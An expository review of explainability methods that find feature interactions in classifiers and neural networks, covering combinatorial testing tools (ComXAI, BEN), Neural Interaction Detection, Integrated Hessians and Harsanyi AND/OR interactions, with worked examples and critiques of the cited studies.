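The covering array for three on-off settings A, B and C had the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110. Suppose only 110 fails. Each of its single values (A on, B on, C off) also occurs in a passing test, so none of them causes the failure alone. The pairs "A on, B on", "A on, C off" and "B on, C off" occur in no other test, so any of the three could be the cause. An extra test, 111, contains only the first of these pairs, so if it passes, that pair is ruled out.

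Kuhn and Kacker (2019), in *An Application of Combinatorial Methods for Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same subtraction to classification. They treat members of a class as failing tests and everything else as passing tests. In the film review network, "never" and "fails" each occur in a text with a negative output, but only texts with a positive output contain both, so subtraction leaves the pair. It finds a real interaction here because the four cases include every combination of the two words and the outputs come from the network itself.

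### ComXAI and the tortoise

*Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype tool called ComXAI. The tool takes an object that a model has assigned to a class and looks for combinations of the object's features that are absent or very rare outside that class. It checks single features first, then pairs, triples and larger groups.

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, an algorithm has classified a tortoise as a reptile. The data describe each animal by 15 yes-or-no features and its number of legs, so the tortoise has 16 single features, 120 pairs and 560 triples. Kuhn and colleagues call the data Animals with Attributes, but ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) describes that set as 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The 16 features match those of UCI's *Zoo* (1990), a table of 101 animals. *Zoo*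 has 96 animals that are not reptiles, including 20 birds, so 76 (79.2%) have no feathers, the same percentage that Kuhn and colleagues give.

No single feature is enough to identify a reptile, since 55.2% of the other animals have no hair, for example. Pairs come closer. Only 2.1% of the others, or two animals, are toothless and have four legs, and 5.2% have four legs and produce no milk. (The paper prints this pair as "milk-producing & four-legged", which must be a slip, because the tortoise produces no milk.) Six triples occur in no other class, as Simos, Garn and colleagues (2022), in *Combinatorial Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, list them:

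- not aquatic, toothless, four legs
- egg-laying, not aquatic, four legs
- not hairy, four legs, cat-sized
- not milk-producing, not aquatic, four legs
- not milk-producing, four legs, cat-sized
- not a predator, toothless, four legs

The three features that individually best separate reptiles from other animals are four legs, toothlessness and cat size. Their combination is not on the list because at least one non-reptile has all three. This is a fair warning about single-feature attribution, since combining the features with the highest individual scores may not identify the class. But Kuhn and colleagues overstate the overlap when they write that "many" animals in the data share these three features. At most two can, because only two are both toothless and four-legged, one of them presumably the platypus.

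The data are also too small to support much of a conclusion about reptiles. The five reptiles in *Zoo* are a pit viper, a sea snake, a slowworm (a legless lizard), a tortoise and a tuatara. All six triples require four legs, so none applies to the first three. A tuatara has teeth, so the two triples that require toothlessness fit only the tortoise. Combinations of features that are missing from a table of 96 animals may also exist in nature. For example, an echidna is a toothless land mammal that lays eggs, and adding one to the table would eliminate the first two triples.

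### A reason for the label, not for the model's decision

The tortoise example uses an assumed answer, "reptile", instead of running a model. ComXAI calculates the explanation from the table and the label, so every model that gives this answer gets the same explanation, whether it used all 16 features or only one.

The same procedure can justify a wrong label. If a network classified an echidna as a reptile, ComXAI would find that none of the 96 other animals is a toothless, four-legged land animal, and would output this as a reason to believe the label.

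To study the model, a user could sort the animals by its predictions instead of their true classes. The combinations would then describe how the model behaved on those animals. However, they would only show which features occur together with a prediction, and the model might be using other features that happen to accompany them.

Kuhn and colleagues argue that their explanations suit the way people think. Psychologists have found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a combination found only in reptiles answers the question "Why a reptile and not another animal?" This is plausible, but the researchers did not test ComXAI on people. They also cite a finding that people prefer simple explanations to more likely ones, so users liking the triples would be poor evidence that the triples were accurate.

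### BEN: masking parts of an image

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, do query the model. They use BEN, a fault-location tool for ordinary software, to look for a counterfactual explanation, which here means a small set of image parts whose removal changes the classification. The method has six steps:

1. Divide the image into about 25 segments at most, each made of nearby pixels of similar colour.
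2. Treat each segment as a setting with two values, masked (all its pixels turned black) or kept. Generate a 2-way test set, which is a covering array for pairs of segments.
3. Run the model on each test image. A test "fails" if the model's answer differs from its answer for the original image.
4. Use BEN to search for an inducing combination, which is a small set of masked and kept segments that makes every test containing it fail. BEN generates more tests to narrow down the suspects.
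5. Take the original image, mask only the segments that are masked in the combination, and run the model again. If the answer changes, show this image to the user as the explanation.
6. If no combination works this way, find a failing test that contains the combination and has as few masked segments as possible. Mask its other masked segments one at a time, starting with the nearest, until the answer changes.

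In one example, an image had 20 segments, giving over a million possible masked versions. The 2-way test set needed only 12, and the model changed its answer for eight of those. After a couple more rounds, BEN found the combination "segment 10 masked, segment 12 masked, segment 17 kept". Masking only segments 10 and 12 changed the model's answer.

Step 5 is essential because an inducing combination may be useless as an explanation. For instance, BEN might find that every test fails if segments 1 and 4 are both kept, but the user still wouldn't know what to remove.

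### Results on 50 photographs

The researchers tested the method on VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, with 50 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| The combination alone changed the answer | 24 |
| The combination and extra segments changed it | 20 |
| BEN found no combination | 6 |

Of the 24 images in the first row, six needed one masked segment, 16 needed two and two needed three. In the second row, eight images needed one extra segment, seven needed two and five needed three to five. One of these was a tiger, which VGG16 classified as an Egyptian cat once six segments were black. Altogether, 28 of the 50 images needed at most two masked segments.

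Chandrasekaran and colleagues count 44 successes, but step 6 can't fail once BEN has found a combination, because the last image BEN tries is the same as a test that has already changed the answer. The more informative number is 24, which excludes the 20 images in the second row, where the combination was not enough by itself.

The test images may be the reason. A small test set that covers all four combinations of masked and visible for every pair of segments has to mask roughly half the segments in a typical image. A combination of segments that changes the answer when half the image is black may not change it when the rest of the image is visible.

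BEN stopped with an error in one of the six failures. In the other five, none of its additional tests changed the model's answer, so BEN lacked the failing test it needs. The researchers suggest starting with larger combinations, larger segments or both. These images may also contain redundant evidence. If several parts of an image are each enough for the same answer, no small set of masked segments will change it.

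### Does BEN save work?

BEN needed an average of 20 to 25 runs of VGG16 per image, while SHAP used 1,000. On the five images the researchers compared, SHAP gave positive scores to the segments that BEN's explanations had removed. VGG16 classified one image of two performers as a stage, but the class changed when part of a performer's body was blacked out. The researchers had not expected this segment to matter, but SHAP also rated it as important.

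The comparison of run counts is less impressive than it looks, because SHAP scores every segment and its users can choose a smaller number of runs. Masking the segments one at a time would be simpler and take at most 25 runs for 25 segments. Masking all 300 pairs as well would bring the total to 325, about a third of SHAP's 1,000. This would find every explanation with one or two segments and show whether a pair was needed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe their sets as minimal, but they don't report checking whether one segment would have been enough in the 16 cases with two.

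BEN's advantage should grow with the number of segments. An image with 100 segments has 4,950 pairs, but in theory ten test images are enough to cover every state of every pair.

Two segments don't necessarily interact inside the network just because both must be masked to change the answer. Suppose "tiger" has a score of 10, the next class has a fixed score of 7, and two segments each add 2 to the tiger score. Masking one leaves 8, so the answer is still "tiger". Masking both leaves 6, and the answer changes. The interaction in the score is 10 − 8 − 8 + 6 = 0. The interaction in the answer, counting "tiger" as 1 and anything else as 0, is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. BEN uses only the answer, so it can't distinguish segments that work together from segments whose separate effects add up to enough to change the answer.

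### Segments, black masks and missing human trials

The explanations depend on how the algorithm divides the image into segments. It groups pixels by colour and position, not by object, so a segment may contain half a face and some background. Smaller segments allow more precise explanations but require more tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used only one segmentation method and one limit on the number of segments, so it is unclear how much their results would change with a different method or limit.

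Blackening part of an image can add evidence as well as remove it. In one of the paper's examples, blackening a single segment changed VGG16's answer from "white stork" to "black stork". Perhaps the segment contained something that identified a white stork, but VGG16 may also have responded to the new black patch. Repeating the test with grey, blurred or white masks would help distinguish these two explanations.

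The researchers acknowledge that a counterfactual explanation should make sense to a person, but they measured quality only by the number of segments removed and whether the classification changed. In another example, masking parts of an image of an Arabian camel changed VGG16's classification to "sarong". It is unclear whether this would help anyone understand why the original classification was "camel", and the researchers didn't ask people.

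They suggest that the method could help developers investigate errors, but leave this to future work. For example, VGG16 classified a picture of a person on a motorcycle as a mountain bike, and the masked segments could show what contributed to the mistake.

### Later work

In *An exploration of combinatorial testing-based approaches to fault localization for explainable AI* (2021), Kampel, Simos and colleagues review these methods and suggest a possible parallel between software testing, human cognition and brain capacity. They cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven", roughly the number of items people can keep in mind at once. If a neural network's decisions depended on as few conditions as software failures do, a complete explanation might be short enough to understand.

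*DeltaExplainer* (2022) replaces BEN with delta debugging, which shrinks a failing input by repeatedly removing parts and checking whether the failure remains. The same approach can find counterfactuals by starting with a large change that alters a decision, then undoing as much of it as possible without restoring the original decision. On eight models trained with real-world data, DeltaExplainer produced better explanations in most cases than DiCE and GeCo, two established counterfactual tools.

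Other researchers now use exact solvers to search for counterfactuals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys this work, which has been especially successful for models that combine many decision trees. According to the survey, a counterfactual should also stay close to realistic data, which a photograph with black patches hardly does. An exact solver can prove that no smaller change exists, but when BEN finds no combination, one may still exist. However, solvers struggle with large image classifiers, as Geng and colleagues found with VGG-19, and they need access to the model's structure, whereas BEN works with any classifier that a user can run.

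Combination frequency differencing builds on ComXAI's approach by comparing how often each combination occurs in two groups. A triple that is common among reptiles would no longer be disqualified because a single echidna has it. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) uses combinations that distinguish the groups to examine training and validation data and to reduce the number of features a model needs. The method performed about as well as principal component analysis, and its results are easier to interpret. These uses don't require the combinations to be the reasons for a model's individual decisions.

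## Finding feature interactions in a network's weights and gradients

BEN treats a network as a black box, changing the input and recording the output. Neural Interaction Detection (NID) and Integrated Hessians use the network's internals. NID uses the weights to give each group of input features one score that applies to all inputs. Integrated Hessians uses derivatives of the output to score pairs of features for one input at a time.

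### Features interact where they meet

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines feature interactions without masking. A group of features interacts if the output can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the group. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), for example, x₁ and x₂ interact, and so do x₂, x₃ and x₄.

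A network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons in its last hidden layer. If each of these neurons is unaffected by at least one feature in a group, the output is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those features, so the group doesn't interact. Features can therefore interact only if they all feed into the same neuron, directly or through earlier layers.

This rules out very little, because in most networks every feature reaches every neuron with at least a tiny weight. NID therefore estimates how strong each interaction is, using only the neurons in the first hidden layer. For a group of features I at neuron i,

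strength = zᵢ × min |wᵢⱼ|, over all features j in I

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j to neuron i, and zᵢ is that neuron's influence on the output. To find zᵢ, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the neuron to the output and adds the products. The sum is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has an influence of 0.5 and absolute incoming weights of 3, 2 and 0.1. The first two features together score 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, while the first and third score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The score uses the smallest weight among the features being combined because a neuron that gives one feature very little weight can't do much to combine it with others. Tsang and colleagues also tried five other kinds of average, but the minimum recovered the most true interactions.

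### Ranking groups without listing them all

Thirty features form over a billion possible groups. NID considers only 29 of them at each first-layer neuron: the two features with the largest absolute weights, the three with the largest, and so on up to all 30. No other group of the same size can score higher at that neuron, because the score depends on the smallest absolute weight in the group. The networks in the experiments had 140 first-layer neurons, which gives at most 140 × 29 = 4,060 candidates. NID adds up each candidate's scores over the neurons where it was the top group of its size, then ranks the candidates by their totals.

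At a single neuron, a larger group never scores higher than the top groups inside it, but it can once scores are added across neurons. Suppose three neurons, each with an influence of 1, have weights of 2, 2 and 1 for three features, with the smallest weight on a different feature at each neuron. Each pair is the top pair at one neuron and scores 2 in total, while the triple is a candidate at all three neurons and scores 1 at each, for a total of 3. This helps NID report a real triple instead of three redundant pairs, but it can also produce a false triple. NID often reports a triple for functions such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, whose interactions are all pairs. A simpler version of NID, which scores every pair and no larger groups, usually handles these cases well.

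To decide how many interactions to keep, Tsang and colleagues build a second model that sums the outputs of small networks, one for each feature and one for each interaction. They add interactions from the top of the ranking until this model predicts as well as the original network.

### Tests on formulas and real data

Tsang and colleagues originally designed NID to find interactions in data, so they train a new network for each dataset. A penalty during training shrinks unimportant weights, and an optional extra network for each feature captures that feature's separate effect.

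The pair version of NID averaged an AUC of 0.92 on data from ten formulas with known interactions. AUC is the chance that a random true pair scores higher than a random false one. Additive Groves, a slower method that compares groups of decision trees with and without a given interaction, averaged 0.87, and three other statistical methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76. With the extra networks, more than three-quarters of NID's lead over Additive Groves came from a single formula. The extra networks lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70 on one formula containing √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which three separate curves can imitate.

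NID did much worse on another test with 200 features, where the interactions were products of two to five features. Depending on the group size, it found 19% to 30% of the true interactions, while a method called Shooter found at least 96%. Shooter had the advantage of assuming that interactions are products. Also, the groups that NID considers at each neuron are nested, but the larger interactions in this test didn't always contain the smaller ones.

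The true interactions in real data are unknown, so Tsang and colleagues added the interactions NID found to a model without interactions and measured how much of the gap between that model and the full network this closed.

| Task | Features | Interactions added (median) | Average group size | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Hourly bike rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 98.8% |
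| Detecting Higgs bosons | 30 | 11 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Telling letters A–M from N–Z | 16 | 1 | 16 | 101.1% |

The house-price result is the most convincing because the top pair was longitude and latitude, which together give a location. The letter result means little because an "interaction" among all 16 features is another unrestricted network, so it was bound to predict about as well as the first.

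### Interactions that cancel out

NID uses absolute weights, so it can't tell whether the effects of two neurons add up or cancel. Tsang and colleagues give an example of complete cancellation:

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ReLU(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The right-hand side has no interaction, but if both weights are 1, each neuron gives the pair a score of 1, for a total of 2. Tsang and colleagues think exact cancellation is highly unlikely because random fluctuations in training would keep the weights from matching. But partial cancellation, which doesn't require matching weights, would also inflate the score.

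In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) object more generally that NID may give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because their first layers can be very different. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) also equals x₁ + x₂, but each neuron receives only one feature, so NID scores the pair 0 instead of 2.

In the film review network, NID gives "never" and "fails" a score of 7, of which 1 comes from h₁ and 6 from h₂. The part from h₁ is spurious. The sum in h₁, x₁ + 2x₂, is never negative for these inputs, so h₁ only adds the words' effects. NID can't detect that this part is spurious because it ignores the constant in a neuron's sum and the range of the inputs.

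It can also miss interactions. If two features feed into separate neurons in the first layer and meet only in the second, their score is zero. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a successor that uses persistent homology, a technique from topology, to measure how features connect through the network.

### Taking the derivative twice

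Janizek and colleagues' own method, Integrated Hessians, extends Integrated Gradients, a single-feature attribution method. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as an input of zeros, to the actual input x. Along the way, it averages the output's sensitivity to each feature:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The score φᵢ is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it again and ask how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

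Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivative measures how much the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. For f = x₁x₂, it is 1 everywhere. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ both equal the average of αβ, which is ¼. The formula for Γᵢᵢ, a feature's main effect, has an extra term with the first derivative.

Janizek and colleagues show that these scores meet several conditions, or axioms:

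- All the scores, including main effects, add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- If a feature interacts with no other feature, its main effect equals its Integrated Gradients score.
- If only two features differ from the baseline, their main effects and interaction account for the whole change in output.
- Networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- For a weighted sum of two networks, the scores are the same weighted sum of the networks' scores.
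- Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ, and features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Sarpong and Commey credit Janizek and colleagues with proving that no other method is consistent with the axioms of Integrated Gradients, but the theorem they cite is about how many points are needed to approximate the integral.

### The trouble with ReLU

A ReLU network is linear within each on-off pattern of its neurons, so its second derivatives there are zero. Features interact only at the bends between these linear pieces, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so a formula based on second derivatives would miss all the interactions.

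Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with a smooth curve when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the curve fall instead of rise. This β sets the sharpness of the curve and is unrelated to the β in the integral. With β = 10, the curve is 0.07 above ReLU at z = 0 and almost identical to it at −1 and 1. A larger β keeps the smoothed network closer to the original, but the integral then needs more sample points. For a network with one layer, the proven bound on the number of points grows with β². Janizek and colleagues generally needed fewer than 300.

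### Interaction that leaks into single features

Baniecki and colleagues show that Integrated Hessians assigns part of each interaction to the individual features. Even for the function x₁x₂, it assigns only half of the output to the pair and counts the other half as main effects, although neither feature has any effect without the other.

The leak can even change the sign of a score. The table shows scores for the film review network with both words present, compared with a baseline where neither is present, using a very sharp SoftPlus curve. The pair column is the sum of the scores for both directions.

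| Method | "never" | "fails" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius transform | −1 | −2 | 6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.96 | −0.04 | 2.08 |
| Meta-attributions | −1 | −2 | 3 + 3 |

Each row adds up to the output of 3, but Integrated Hessians gives "never" a positive main effect even though the word alone lowers the rating.

Baniecki and colleagues propose meta-attributions as an alternative. They calculate a feature's attribution with every other feature masked, then measure how it changes as they unmask the others. For example, if the Integrated Gradients score of "never" is −1 alone and 2 with "fails" present, then "fails" contributes 3 to that score. The effect of "fails" on the score of "never" need not equal the effect of "never" on the score of "fails". The method works with any single-feature attribution, including those designed for language models.

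### Does Integrated Hessians find the right pairs?

Janizek and colleagues generated data in which the correct answer was the sum of 20 interactions among ten features. They removed interactions in the order each method ranked them and retrained the network each time. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term by random noise. A better ranking should make the error rise faster. They repeated the test for five kinds of interaction, such as products and maximums.

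Integrated Hessians did better than NID and three other fast methods in all five cases, and about as well as two methods based on Shapley values. The Shapley-based methods are much slower. With 500 features, even an approximate version would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs. The comparison with NID is somewhat unequal, because NID ranks feature pairs once for the whole dataset, while Integrated Hessians can rank them differently for each input.

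Scores for individual inputs are useful for text. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, correctly rated "this movie was not bad" as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated the sentence as negative and showed mostly negative interactions.

In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives interacted positively with one another. This is a sign of redundancy, since each additional adjective lowers the rating by less than it would alone. A positive interaction between words that lower the output can therefore mean that they are redundant rather than complementary.

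### What the scores reveal about hidden layers

NID's score at a single neuron shows where features may combine, but the final score sums over all the neurons and uses one number per neuron to summarize the effect of all later layers. NID also doesn't show when a neuron is active or what logical rule it computes. Feature channel coding is an attempt to read this information from the weights.

Integrated Hessians reveals even less about hidden layers, because it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. It therefore avoids NID's false positive in the cancellation example, but its scores can't show how a network arrives at its output. One could treat a hidden layer's activations as the inputs, but the scores would then describe only the layers after it.

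### Recent comparisons and extensions

NID and Integrated Hessians are still used in biology. *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks* (van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues, 2025) compares them with DFIM, which changes one feature and measures how the attributions of the others change. Its version of Integrated Hessians averages over many baselines. On simulated genetic data with pure interactions, the average area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.70 for DFIM, 0.68 for Integrated Hessians and 0.63 for NID. On more realistic simulations, NID was usually the best of the three.

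How well the network had learned mattered more than the choice of method. Among the networks that predicted best on the first type of data, the scores rose to 0.98, 0.95 and 0.89. Methods that don't use neural networks often did better still, which is a reason to doubt that training a network is the best way to find interactions in data. This matters less if the aim is to explain an existing network.

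Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data*, found that NID detected interacting pairs well and was by far the fastest of the methods they compared. It was less reliable than methods based on decision trees or logical formulas at ranking the correct group of three first.

Integrated Hessians scores only pairs, but later work extends the idea to larger groups. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives the same pair scores from a more general theory and applies attribution a third time to score triples. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to find interacting pairs in images and merges them into larger groups, with the help of a model that outlines objects.

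Neither original method suits today's large language models. NID works only on plain feed-forward networks, which excludes models with attention. Baniecki and colleagues consider second derivatives too computationally demanding for large inputs. SPEX avoids both problems because it needs only the model's outputs on masked inputs.

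## Harsanyi interactions: splitting an output or a hidden layer into AND and OR terms

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University calculates interactions from a network's outputs on masked inputs, so its method doesn't need second derivatives, as Integrated Hessians does. The group also goes further than most researchers in this field by claiming that a trained network's output is the sum of a few AND and OR terms, and that these terms are the basic patterns the network uses. It has extended the method to hidden layers and used it to study overfitting and language models.

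### Two ways to write the same output

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the Möbius transform of the masked output function f to measure the interaction among a group of input parts. The paper usually sets f to the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The transform takes the effect of the whole group and uses inclusion and exclusion to remove what smaller groups already account for. Game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi.

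In the film review network, these are the −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 6 for the pair. Each is an AND term, which contributes only if every word in its group is present. Masking "never" leaves only the −2, which equals the network's output for "fails" alone.

AND terms are a clumsy way to describe redundancy. Suppose that any one of ten words of praise raises a score by 3, and that further words add nothing. Describing this with AND terms takes 1,023 of them, each equal to 3 or −3. A single OR term, which contributes as soon as at least one of its words is present, does the same job. The group therefore splits the output into two functions, f = f_and + f_or. It calculates AND terms from the first and OR terms from the second:

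I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f_or(all parts except T), summed over every subset T of S

The mathematics does not determine how to split f. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the terms, which tends to push many terms to zero.

### Any function passes the matching test

The terms add up to the network's output for the full input and for every masked version of it, a property Ren and colleagues call universal matching. This follows from arithmetic alone. Ten words have 1,024 masked versions, and the formula turns their outputs into 1,024 terms from which one can recover the outputs. It would do the same for 1,024 random numbers. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason to regard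 interactions as part of a language model's internal logic, but the theorem holds for every function, so it can't support a claim about any particular network.

The claim that few of the terms are large is empirical and could easily be false. Random outputs would make almost all the terms large, because the formula for a group S adds up the noise in 2^|S| outputs.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, counted the large, or "salient", terms in image classifiers, a network for 3D shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They divided each input into nine or ten parts, which gives about 1,000 or 2,000 possible AND and OR terms. Depending on the model, an input had between 10.2 and 79.1 salient terms on average. The 100 largest terms predicted the outputs for all masked versions almost perfectly,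 with an R² of 0.997. These 100 terms approximate up to 1,024 outputs, but if the parts mostly act separately, a formula with one score per part, or about ten terms, may come close too. The compression would be more impressive if that simpler formula did much worse.

### When theory predicts few terms

Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few salient interactions under three conditions, whatever its architecture:

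1. No interaction involves more than M parts, where M is smaller than the total number of parts.
2. The average output rises with the number of visible parts.
3. The average output doesn't collapse when parts are hidden. With m′ parts visible, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m parts visible. If p = 1, for example, showing half as many parts leaves at least half of the average output.

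They checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences and three language models from 2022 and 2023, using ten words per sentence. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet condition 2 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
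| Upper limit according to the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

So condition 2 fails for 10% to 15% of sentences. Those sentences have more salient interactions than the rest, but still few of the 1,024 possible. Condition 3 looks mild, with an average p between 1.1 and 1.2. Condition 1 had almost no effect on the calculated limits, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which excludes only the group of all ten words.

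The film review network fails condition 2. Its average output is 0 with no words visible, −1.5 with one, and 3 with both. Networks may fail the condition on other sentences with negation too, because when one word reverses the meaning of another, the average can be misleading until both are visible.

Interactions that cancel out leave a more serious gap. The averages in conditions 2 and 3 depend only on the sum of all interactions of each size. If ten pairs of words have interactions of 5 and ten others have interactions of −5, the averages are the same as if no pair interacted. The theorem's limit therefore rises as more interactions cancel, and Ren and colleagues have to measure the cancellation because they can't prove that it is small. So one has to know the interactions before calculating the limit on their number.

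They also list functions with many large interactions. One is deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, where every digit matters. Another, if only AND terms are used, is an OR over many parts, such as recognising the sky from any of several blue patches.

Zhang, Ren and Lou's newer version drops the limit on size and also covers OR terms. It requires only that the average output rises with the number of visible parts and that the rise is smooth, and they report that both conditions hold for most inputs. The amount of cancellation still has to be measured. On average, 38% of the total interaction strength remained after cancellation in language models and 25% in image classifiers.

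### Reading interactions from hidden layers

A hidden layer produces many numbers, but the interaction formula needs a single score. Cheng and colleagues obtain one as follows:

1. Keep the trained network fixed and train a linear classifier, known as a probe, to do the same task from one layer's activations.
2. Mask the input parts in every combination and record the probe's log-odds for the correct class.
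3. Calculate AND and OR terms from these scores, choosing the split with the smallest total. To remove noise, each score may shift by up to 4% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked scores.
4. Compare the terms with those for the network's final output.

The terms still describe groups of input parts, not groups of neurons. If two words have an interaction of 5 in a middle layer and 3 in the final output, the overlap is 3 and the other 2 count as forgotten. If the values are swapped, the overlap is still 3 and the other 2 count as new. If the signs differ, there is no overlap.

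A linear probe is a sensible choice because it adds few interactions of its own. With two classes, its log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations, so any interaction must come from the layers before it. In the review network, a probe on the raw inputs would show no interaction between "never" and "fails", while a probe on h₁ and h₂ could show one. With ten classes, the log-odds of one class depend non-linearly on the other nine scores, so the probe may add interactions itself.

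The experiments used 100 MNIST images, 30 CIFAR-10 images and 50 sentences from film reviews. Each input had ten parts, or 12 for CIFAR-10. An average MNIST image had about 21.8 salient terms in the final output, and a CIFAR-10 image about 45.6. Cheng and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers in most networks learn the interactions behind the final output along with many redundant ones, which later layers remove. Their more detailed descriptions show that the networks differ:

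| Networks | Early layers | Middle layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (MNIST, CIFAR-10) | learn final interactions | learn final interactions | forget large groups |
| MLP-7, VGG-11 (CIFAR-10) | learn little of use | learn final interactions, few redundant ones | change little |
| BERT, DistilBERT (film reviews) | learn little of use | learn final interactions and many redundant ones | forget redundant ones |

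The general pattern fits the two language networks well, but not MLP-7 or VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

"Learn" and "forget" also go beyond what a probe can measure. A layer gets all its information from earlier layers, so an interaction that seems to appear in layer 5 may already have been in layer 4 in a form that a linear probe can't read. And when a probe finds an interaction that is missing from the final output, the network may never have used it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they want to study such redundant features and are asking how directly a layer's features can serve the task. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it doesn't show that later layers actively remove anything. One could test whether a "redundant" interaction matters by changing the activations that carry it and checking whether the output changes.

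### Large groups and overfitting

Interactions among many parts seem to generalise worse than those among few. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of a set of photographs. Among single-part terms, over 70% of the total effect in one copy came from terms that were also salient in the other, with the same sign. Among six-part terms, the share was about 33%.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, link such large groups to overfitting. When the gap between a network's training and test errors began to widen, interactions among many parts appeared, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. These interactions appeared for only some inputs, which the researchers call confusing samples.

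To find out what determines which inputs these are, they trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect and compared the average size of the interactions for each test input. The networks were ResNet-56, which classifies CIFAR-10 images, and BERT-Tiny, a very small language model.

| What differed | Early layers | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| parameters of the early layers | different | different |
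| training data, with no overlap | same | similar |
| initial parameters of the later layers | same | similar |
| architecture (ResNet-56 or ResNet-32) | same | similar |

For ResNet-56, sharing only the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar, even with different training data. The researchers conclude that the random values in the early layers determine which inputs confuse a network. But they judged similarity by eye from scatter plots, and each ResNet-56 in the tests with separate training data was trained on only 1,000 images. The masking may also contribute to the result, because for images they masked intermediate features instead of pixels, and networks with the same early layers may have had the same features to mask.

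The network can still classify a confusing sample correctly, and some confusing samples had enough other interactions for a confident classification. Many of the inputs with the largest errors had few interactions of any kind, so little could cancel out.

Arithmetic alone can also make large groups look unreliable. The interaction of k parts combines 2ᵏ outputs. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the interaction is 0.2 for a pair but 1.6 for a group of eight. Cheng and colleagues also found large groups less stable. To check whether noise made their comparison unfair, they added noise to images and found that the pixels' noise-to-signal ratio was about the same for groups of all sizes. But this doesn't address how noise builds up when the formula adds and subtracts outputs. The 4% allowance for noise probably removes only part of this buildup.

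### Language models in 2026

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared the interactions that pairs of open language models used to predict the same next word. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. For each prediction, models had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. If two models each picked 80 of the roughly 2,000 possible terms at random, they would have about three in common, half of them with the same sign, which is close to the low end of the observed range but far below the high end.

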